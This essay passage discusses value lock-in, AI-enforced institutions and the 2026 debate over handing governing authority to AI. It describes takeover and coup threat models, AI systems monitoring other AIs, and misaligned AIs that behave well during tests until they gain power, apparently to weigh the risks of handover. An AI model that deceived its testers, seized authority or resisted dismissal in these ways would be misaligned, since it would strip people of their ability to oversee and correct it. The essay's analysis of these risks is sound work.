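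The institution could deal with human or artificial enemies by assigning a loyal AI to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman put the rental price of enough computing power to match a human brain at about $10 an hour in 2022. Watching eight billion people around the clock at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. A hundredfold fall in price would cut this to $7 trillion. They report that computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade, so such a fall might take one to three decades.

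They doubt so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It could even let people vote to change its policies. Alien civilisations might overpower it, but probably not for billions of years.

### What the argument leaves open

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They do not claim that lock-in would be possible as soon as such AI exists, or that it is likely or would be good. Nearly everyone might refuse to build an institution they could not later change, or people might reach similar values after enough reflection, in which case it would matter little who acted first. But they think values might stabilise without much deliberate effort if people stopped ageing,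 technology stopped changing and AI could serve any goal equally well.

They think the arguments about storage and outside interference are solid but are less sure about alignment and drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by giving up all progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

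Dai objected that feasibility may be the wrong question. If the only reliable method of lock-in destroyed 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than the method's reliability. This is a strong point against anyone who hopes to lock in good values, since they would want a flourishing civilisation. It is less reassuring about tyrants, who might accept permanent stagnation to stay in power.

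### Events that could fix the path

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, asks how likely lasting effects are. He prefers to speak of path-dependence because there is no sharp line between lock-in and any other event that changes the long-run odds. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, for instance, its government might later change beyond recognition, yet the future could still depend on which country had won. MacAskill lists several events that could have such effects:

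- People create AI-enforced institutions. An AI controls the military and police machines, enforces a constitution and consults its original version about difficult cases, as if American judges could ask James Madison what he meant.
- Power becomes concentrated in one country, alliance or person. A world dictator could still have a change of heart, but would never have to listen to critics.
- People settle other star systems. If these are much easier to defend than to attack, the first owners might keep them indefinitely.
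- The first immortal beings appear. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.
- People design most new beings and choose what they will want.
- People gain precise control over their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot might make his faith immune to evidence, and others might do something similar under social pressure.

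MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. His estimate is a judgement, not the result of a model. Some items on the list also depend on one another. Sandberg's figure suggests that an immortal dictator would need other protections. It is uncertain whether defenders in space would have the advantage.

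A regime could build permanent control in stages. MacAskill describes rulers who can secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It would take 17 such periods to pass a million years. If each had a 95% chance of going to plan, the chance of all 17 doing so would be about 42%. Maintaining that 95% chance would become much harder as the periods lengthened. The seventeenth alone would last about 655,000 years, so the annual risk of losing power would have to be below 8 in 100 million. Lock-in could therefore begin with modest means, but the rulers would have to keep becoming more secure.

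### Designing successors as a form of lock-in

In 1958, Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. By 2021 the figure was 94%. Some people changed their minds, but many who disapproved died, and their grandchildren grew up with other views. If Americans in 1958 had been able to design their grandchildren's opinions, the change might never have happened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that an AI trained in the 1960s would have had moral defects that many people at the time would not have noticed.

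This is why designing successors can itself be a form of lock-in. People who come to hate a law can break it or campaign against it, but successors designed to support it would not want to do either. MacAskill expects that a dictator with this power would hardly need secret police, because his subjects would sincerely approve of him. Even without a dictator, millions of well-meaning parents and companies could together entrench the moral views that seemed obvious at the time, without planning to, if each gave those views to the new minds they created.

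*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a formal model of a milder form of lock-in, in which AI pulls its users towards values that its developer has chosen. In the model, this pull makes subcultures less distinct even if their members have little influence on one another. Values can also converge on a consensus that suits most groups badly, and this is more likely in networks where a few people have very many connections. The model does not establish how strong these effects are in real societies, but it illustrates how moral change could slow without anyone forbidding it.

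Makers could reduce the risk of lock-in by giving different minds different starting views and leaving them free to revise those views, as Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend. Shulman and Bostrom's plan for a digital majority designed to protect humans is a proposal for lock-in, though its aim is benign.

### Whether the living may bind the unborn

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. Using mortality tables, he calculated that most adults alive at any given time would be dead within about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing one any longer was an act of force and not of right.

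The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that present governments do not rule future people, because later generations can repeal any law they dislike. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) explain his argument in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*. Jefferson had considered this point and thought repeal was not enough, because factions and corrupt legislatures can prevent a majority from getting its way. Even if Beckman's argument is right about ordinary laws, it would not apply to a constitution that an AI enforced forever. The people who wrote it would be ruling people who could neither consent to it nor repeal it. Some philosophers define freedom as not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power, and think that each generation already dominates later ones to some extent. Lock-in would make that domination far more complete.

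Jefferson's rule also depends on people dying. If the first digital citizens never died, the same majority would still be alive after 19 years. The principle that the earth belongs to the living would permanently favour the first generation, and minds created later might never get their turn.

Madison replied to Jefferson that the living inherit benefits from the dead, so they may fairly inherit some obligations too. He also feared that a government with an expiry date would invite violent struggles and make property insecure. Another argument for entrenchment is that without it, a majority might destroy its own ability to correct mistakes. Germany's 1949 constitution, written after the Nazis had used legal powers to dismantle democracy, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity.

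But people can entrench injustice in the same way. In March 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, the United States Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it, and the country abolished slavery in 1865. Even if the amendment had been ratified, later Americans could have reinterpreted it, ignored it or replaced the whole constitution. AI enforcement would remove these options, whether the constitution was good or bad.

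Schmidt and Barrett explore the view that we should often give significant weight to very long-term effects when we evaluate institutions. If a good institution would benefit trillions of people, this view could seem to favour locking it in, even without their consent, but locking in a bad one could harm just as many. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that uncertainty about the correct values is a reason to prefer free societies, which are less likely to lock in contested values and may be better at discovering mistakes. They also recommend institutions that are good at improving themselves. They find the case for judging institutions by their effects over the next few thousand years more plausible than the case for looking millions of years ahead, which requires more disputed assumptions.

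### Two opposite mistakes

Humans who tried to bind their successors could easily bind them to a mistake. Suppose people write a permanent constitution with 20 principles and are right to be 95% confident in each. If errors in different principles are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is about 36%. So a permanent constitution should be very short, if it should exist at all.

Leaving successors entirely free would be dangerous too. They might decide, after honest reflection, that humans use too much land and energy for the little they contribute. Freedom would also leave the commitment problem unsolved, because nothing would hold successors to a promise to share resources once they were stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could make binding, indefinitely long commitments possible. If both sides could inspect an AI that would enforce the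 promise, humans would have less reason to attack first. The same technology could let a country commit itself irrevocably to nuclear retaliation, even when retaliating would hurt its own people.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention a middle course, an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution could also prevent anyone else from locking in worse values. But if digital minds outnumbered humans, they could vote away human protections, so some of these protections would have to be exempt from voting.

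Suppose the only permanent rule is that nobody may kill humans or take the resources they need to live and govern themselves. Even this rule, which seems about as safe as a permanent rule could be, could go wrong in its details. If "human" means someone born to a human mother, the rule doesn't protect an emulation of somebody's sister or a child who grew in an artificial womb. If the rule guarantees every human a fixed amount of land and energy, and the population grows by 1% a year, humans will be entitled to about 21,000 times as much after a thousand years. A fixed total would avoid that, but each person's share would shrink as the population grew.

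Somebody would therefore have to interpret the rule, and an interpreter strong enough to enforce it against every successor would be too strong for humans to correct. Humans could try out an interpreter for short terms while they could still replace it. They would learn how it handled ordinary disputes, but not how it would behave once nobody could remove it. An expiry date would not help if it fell after successors had become stronger, because they could decline to renew the protection.

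## Proposals to hand governing authority to AI

An AI that permanently enforced a rule protecting humans would already hold a large share of governing authority. In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued publicly about whether humans should deliberately give AI that much authority, or even all governing authority. They called the idea "handover" or "handoff", and the belief in it "handoverism".

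The idea of handing government to AI appears in the Culture novels, which the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks published from 1987 onwards. In them, machines called Minds run a rich civilisation whose human citizens live well under their care. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter essay, reports that Elon Musk calls these novels the best picture of an AI future. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good AI future.

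### What counts as a handover

A handover is a deliberate transfer of governing authority from humans to AI while humans are still alive, whereas in a takeover the AI seizes power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) describes the usual fear, which is that people will develop superhuman AI that is misaligned and power-seeking, and that it will seize power for itself. The paper also warns of a coup, in which the AI seizes power for a small group that controls it. A handover could hide such a coup if the company that trained the AI could still secretly adjust the AI's aims.

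The essayist Scott Alexander defended handover in October 2026 in *Against Against Handover*. As Parekh explains, Alexander distinguishes it from "successionism", the view that AI should rule the Earth even at humans' expense. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects that view. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible. The two views differ more in motive than in who ends up in charge, because a complete and permanent handover would itself be a succession.

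Handover also differs from everyday delegation, in which a person chooses the aim and can take the job back. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that his AI coding assistant already makes some decisions for him.

| Case | What the AI decides | Who chooses its aim | Who can remove it | Handover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Speed, lane and route | The passenger, within traffic law | The owner or a regulator | No |
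| AI central bank | Interest rates | The legislature | The legislature | Partial |
| AI legislature that voters can dismiss | Laws and taxes | The AI, within a constitution | Voters | Yes, until voters end it |
| AI legislature that nobody can dismiss | Laws and taxes | The AI | Nobody | Complete |

The Bank of England shows how partial authority can work. It has set interest rates itself since the late 1990s, but the government chooses the inflation target, and the Treasury can give the Bank orders in extreme economic circumstances. An AI in the same position would have real authority over one matter.

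The two legislatures in the table might pass identical laws for decades, and people would notice the difference only when most of them wanted a change of government.

An AI's title is a poor guide to how much governing authority it has. In 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI "minister" called Diella to handle public contracts, but Rama remained responsible for it. An AI adviser with no title would have much more authority if no minister dared to overrule it.

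### Alexander's defence and his five schemes

Handing authority to AI seems less strange if one thinks of the state as a service provider. People who hire a plumber want the leak fixed and don't expect to vote on how he fixes it. States provide security, courts, roads and pensions, and human politicians often manage these services badly. If an aligned AI could manage them much better, insisting on human politicians would mean accepting worse services in order to have humans in charge.

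But people choose what the plumber works on and can call a different one next time, while a state decides which services everyone gets and makes everyone pay for them. The comparison therefore gives much more support to an AI government that people can dismiss than to one they cannot.

Parekh calls Alexander's five schemes, in order, Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first four names refer to familiar political models, which suggest what each AI would decide, who could remove it and what could go wrong.

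**Kemalist AI.** Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. It let politicians govern, but overthrew governments it considered a threat to the republic. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave ordinary decisions to elected humans and intervene only to protect the constitution. It would be useless as a guardian if the government of the day could remove it, though a very large majority might have that power. The danger is that the AI would decide what counts as an emergency. After their coup in 1980, Turkey's generals detained hundreds of thousands of people and had a new constitution written to suit themselves.

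**President Claude.** As the name implies, one of Anthropic's AI models would head the executive. If it had the usual powers of a president, it would run the ministries and command the army under laws passed by a legislature, and voters or legislators could remove it. But enforcing its removal might require the forces it commanded. If its copies filled the army and the ministries, as in Shulman's superorganisms, all of them might obey an illegal order. Anthropic could also retain some influence over a president it had trained.

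In a **Parliament of Angels**, many benevolent AIs would presumably debate and vote on laws, perhaps each representing a different group or moral outlook. Voters could dismiss individual members, unless the AIs chose their own replacements. The benefit of having many members depends on how much they differ. If 101 AIs each had a 60% chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, it would be right only 60% of the time, and their unanimity would make the wrong answers look convincing.

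An AI night watchman, like the night-watchman state in political theory, would protect people from violence, theft and fraud and leave most other decisions to humans. It would decide less than an AI president, but it would still have to be stronger than anyone it might need to stop, probably including anyone who tried to remove it. Its limits would then depend on how it interpreted its job. To prevent mass killing, for example, it could reasonably inspect laboratories, then ban some research, then read the messages of people who might be doing that research in secret.

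**God.** In the last scheme, the AI decides everything, including how much to leave to humans, and nobody can remove it. Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". According to *Handing over humanity* (2026), by the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo, Alexander seems to favour this scheme. A benevolent AI might leave most decisions to humans, since most humans would want that. But humans would govern themselves only with its permission, like the creatures in Hume's example. If people had misjudged the AI, they could not correct the mistake.

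### The order of a transfer

Alexander's schemes describe end states, and a practical plan would also have to describe how to reach them. Teslo complains that concrete accounts of what handover would look like in practice are hard to find. The most concrete one she has found is *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community.

Any plan to transfer authority in stages has to specify which powers move first, what evidence would justify the next stage, and who could stop the process. The order may matter more than the speed, because a government that keeps its army can dismiss an AI that sets taxes, but may be unable to dismiss one that commands the army. Small claims courts, tax collection and transport would be sensible places to start, because people could compare the AI's results with those of human officials and take the work back. Control of the police, the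 army and the computers on which the AI runs should be transferred last, if at all.

Even then, good performance in the early stages would be weak evidence of how the AI would perform in the last one, just as a trial term would be weak evidence of how the interpreter of a permanent rule would behave afterwards.

### Inevitability and self-determination

In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, attacked what he called the "silent consensus" of the AI industry, as The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*. He said the industry largely accepts that AI will surpass human intelligence and take increasing control of companies and governments. In his view, people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not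 because they think it is good. He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

Ball cites the labour market as evidence against inevitability. He argues that a believer in the consensus who had heard today's AI systems described five or ten years ago would have predicted much more unemployment than there is. This is a fair criticism of past forecasts, but it is mainly evidence about how fast change happens. In the economic model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise before they collapse, so healthy employment today is compatible with their argument. Ball also conceded that many basic principles of liberalism might have to go if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors.

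Teslo objects to handing authority to AI even if it goes well. She describes a future in which humans are "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in that future, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also worries about how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work.

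Part of her essay describes attitudes in San Francisco, where she had moved three weeks earlier. One employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Parekh reports her estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, as does a higher share of people in core roles inside them. These are impressions from conversations, not survey results, but they suggest that much of the support for handover comes from resignation.

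Mowshowitz quotes a less resigned answer from an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon". Roon wrote that opposing handover in principle is easy, but that organisations that have bet on AI have been the most successful, so organisations keep giving more of themselves to it. This plausibly explains how authority could move to AI without a formal decision, but it gives no reason to think the result would be good. A process that nobody chose would also be gradual disempowerment rather than handover.

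### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that AI should maximise human empowerment, and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability.

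A limit on how much cleverer than people an AI may be would address one cause of handover, since people have less reason to defer to a machine only slightly cleverer than they are. But there is no agreed way to measure that difference. The number and speed of AI systems matter too. A million copies of a model no cleverer than a good civil servant, each working ten times as fast, could run a government that no human could follow in detail. The limit would therefore have to cover what AI systems are allowed to control as well as how clever they are.

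The statement also praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing concentrations of power. Competition gives every company a reason to exceed a shared limit slightly, so the proposal depends heavily on enforcement. OpenAI would benefit commercially from a limit that bound its rivals, though this doesn't show the limit is a bad idea.

### The dispute over Anthropic

Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that some employees of Anthropic think humanity will hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI, and quoted critics who saw a slippery slope towards forfeiting free will. Executives at rival companies had been speaking up for human control without naming Anthropic.

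Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said his essays consistently stressed the need for AI to be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". According to Newsweek, he also distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Mowshowitz calls the Axios framing uncharitable and thinks the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing he found to the alleged view was a 2023 company slide, which he doubts went through full corporate approval. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, reports that the slide came out in litigation and described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing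 and from more explicit statements by other company leaders. One of them may be Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder. Parekh notes that Brown said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff".

A slide and a colleague's forecast are weak evidence of what Amodei wants. People can also expect something without supporting it.

His distinction between governing and completing tasks is sound for a car but harder to apply to government, because governing consists largely of tasks. If one AI drafts the budget, another forecasts its effects and a third checks their work, each is completing a task, yet the minister who signs the result may have decided nothing. A commitment to democratic processes also doesn't settle what people should do if a democracy votes to hand over authority to AI. Lovely, by contrast, objects that nobody voted for AI companies to replace human workers, and that voters would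 refuse if they had the chance.

### Whether there is a stable alternative

Mowshowitz dislikes handover too, but he argues that its opponents have nothing better. As far as he can tell, every alternative except not building superintelligent AI at all either involves something worse or would soon collapse. He thinks most AI companies know that handover is deeply unwanted and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will find a solution.

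The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world, while people stayed in charge of the aligned AIs. Mowshowitz praises Barak's account, but says it would require a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Parekh prefers billions of AIs working for eight billion people to one or two AIs in charge. That would avoid a single ruler, but the AIs would compete, and people who let theirs act without waiting for approval would have an advantage over those who required it.

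Mowshowitz's challenge is a strong one, but his own exception needs to pass the same test. Not building superintelligence requires an agreement that holds for as long as somebody could build it. Suppose handover carries a 20% chance of disaster, unrestrained competition between superintelligences 50%, and a ban that holds 5%. If a failed ban leads to unrestrained competition, and *h* is the chance that the ban holds, the risk of trying one is

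5*h* + 50(1 − *h*) per cent.

This is less than 20% only if *h* is above two-thirds. The figures are invented, but they show why people who agree about the dangers of AI can disagree about handover. Someone who thinks no ban could last will see handover as the least bad option.

The calculation includes only the losses from disasters. Teslo would object that a successful handover is also a great loss, and anyone who agrees with her should accept a less reliable ban.

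### Whether anyone could verify the ruler's aims

Alexander's strongest scheme applies only if people determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could determine this. Tests can catch an AI that behaves badly when it thinks it is safe to do so, but an AI that wants power has a strong incentive to behave well until it has gained it.

Suppose that before testing there is a 90% chance that an AI is aligned, a 9% chance that it is misaligned in a way that each test has a 50% chance of revealing, and a 1% chance that it is misaligned and clever enough to pass every test. If it passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is aligned rises to about 98.9%. If it passes a thousand more, the chance is still about 98.9%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the kind of misalignment that tests cannot detect. A 1.1% risk might be acceptable for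 an AI that people can dismiss, but it is very high for one that will rule everybody forever.

If researchers could read an AI's aims directly from its internal workings, they could detect an AI that behaved well only during tests. The method would have to be reliable even on AIs more capable than the people using it.

Another question is whose satisfaction counts. Even if an AI were perfectly aligned with the intentions of the few hundred people who built it, everyone else would still be governed by those intentions.

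### Whether good government is enough

The philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) treats authority as a service. Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by following their own judgement. A pilot, for example, should obey an air traffic controller because the controller can see all the planes. Raz makes an exception where it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. His account would easily allow AI to direct air traffic, but not to choose people's careers or religion, even if it would choose better. The account is harder to apply to collective decisions, such as how much a country should sacrifice for future generations.

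In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill objected to rule by even a perfect despot, who he thought would have to be all-seeing as well as good. One superhuman mind would be "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people", who would stop thinking about public matters because their thoughts made no difference. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) connects handing government to AI with handing it much smaller tasks. Zhou had the same feeling when he read Alexander's proposal as when he sat through a presentation whose slides Claude had obviously written.

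Mill's prediction may be wrong about some people, since retired people with no influence often read, argue and learn languages. The prediction is more convincing about the skills that self-government needs, such as settling disputes with neighbours, because people would rarely have to use them.

Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines under American rule, said he would rather see his country run like hell by Filipinos than like heaven by Americans, because Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. His argument concerns outcomes as well as dignity, since a good government that nobody can replace may not stay good. The same objection applies to Wikler's guardians.

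Outcomes can matter more in an emergency. If an AI ruler were the only way to prevent human extinction, few people would insist on a referendum first. But this would justify AI rule only while the emergency lasted. The early Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with crises and limited their terms to six months.

### Public opinion on AI rule

In 2019, IE University in Spain asked about 2,500 Europeans how they felt about letting an AI make important decisions about the running of their country. A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour. In 2021, it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Of the Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, but 69% of British respondents were against. In China 75% were in favour, and in the United States 60% were against.

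The two surveys used different questions in different countries, so their results don't show that support for AI rule doubled in two years. The 2021 question also involved removing some politicians, which many people would support regardless of what replaced them. Both surveys were done before most people had used a chatbot, and neither included a question about giving AI power permanently.

More recent evidence points the other way. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) mentions a poll in which a large majority rejected a blissful, carefree life as well-kept pets, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions. The word "pets" probably made people more likely to refuse. Williams says handing authority to AI is extremely unpopular with the general public, though popular in some AI circles in San Francisco and Berkeley. People could consistently want an AI to replace some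 of their politicians and still want to keep their right to choose who governs. A better survey would ask the same people about an AI government they could vote out after four years and one they could not.

### Consent for later generations

Even a unanimous vote to hand authority to an AI would bind people not yet born. John Locke held that a father cannot bind his children by any agreement. He thought children consented to a government when they grew up and accepted its protection, but this is plausible only if they could leave, and no one could leave the territory of an AI that governed the whole world.

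Handoverists could reply that parents rightly make some irreversible decisions for their children, such as consenting to surgery. If later generations will exist only because an AI prevented a catastrophe, they would presumably have wanted people to hand over authority to it. This is a good argument for giving the AI whatever powers it needs to prevent the catastrophe, but not for also giving it control of schools, taxes and family law, just as parents' right to consent to surgery does not entitle them to choose whom their child marries.

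Denmark made something like this kind of handover in 1660. After a disastrous war with Sweden, representatives of the clergy and townspeople, with the nobles' reluctant agreement, made the monarchy hereditary, released King Frederick III from the charter that limited his power, and left him to write a new constitution. His constitution, issued in 1665, made him and his descendants absolute rulers. It required them to keep the Lutheran faith and hold the kingdom together, and forbade them to weaken their own power. Absolute rule lasted until 1848, when a crowd marched on the palace in Copenhagen and a new king, Frederick VII, gave it up.

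So a handover can end even when the law provides no way to reverse it. But Danes lived for nearly two centuries under a choice that a few hundred men had made. Ending it depended on conditions that might be absent under an AI ruler, such as a new king with his own views and soldiers who might not have fired on the crowd.

### Taking authority back

A written right to dismiss an AI government would be of little use if officials had lost the skill to govern, as in Sahoo's scenario. Suppose a country reviews its AI government every five years, and in each period there is a 5% chance that officials lose the ability to govern without it. After fifty years, there is about a 40% chance that this has happened, even if every review found that the AI was doing well.

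Airlines face a smaller version of this problem, and have pilots practise flying by hand. A country could run its government without AI for one month each year. Services would get worse during that month, and the public would have to accept this to remain able to dismiss the AI. If a month without it became unbearable, the country would learn, while it still had time to train more people, that the handover was becoming permanent.

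Such a drill would test the humans more than the AI, because an AI that knew it would return to office the next month would have little reason to resist. To find out whether it would accept a real dismissal, voters would have to remove it permanently at least once, preferably before it controlled the army, and replace it with a different system or with people.
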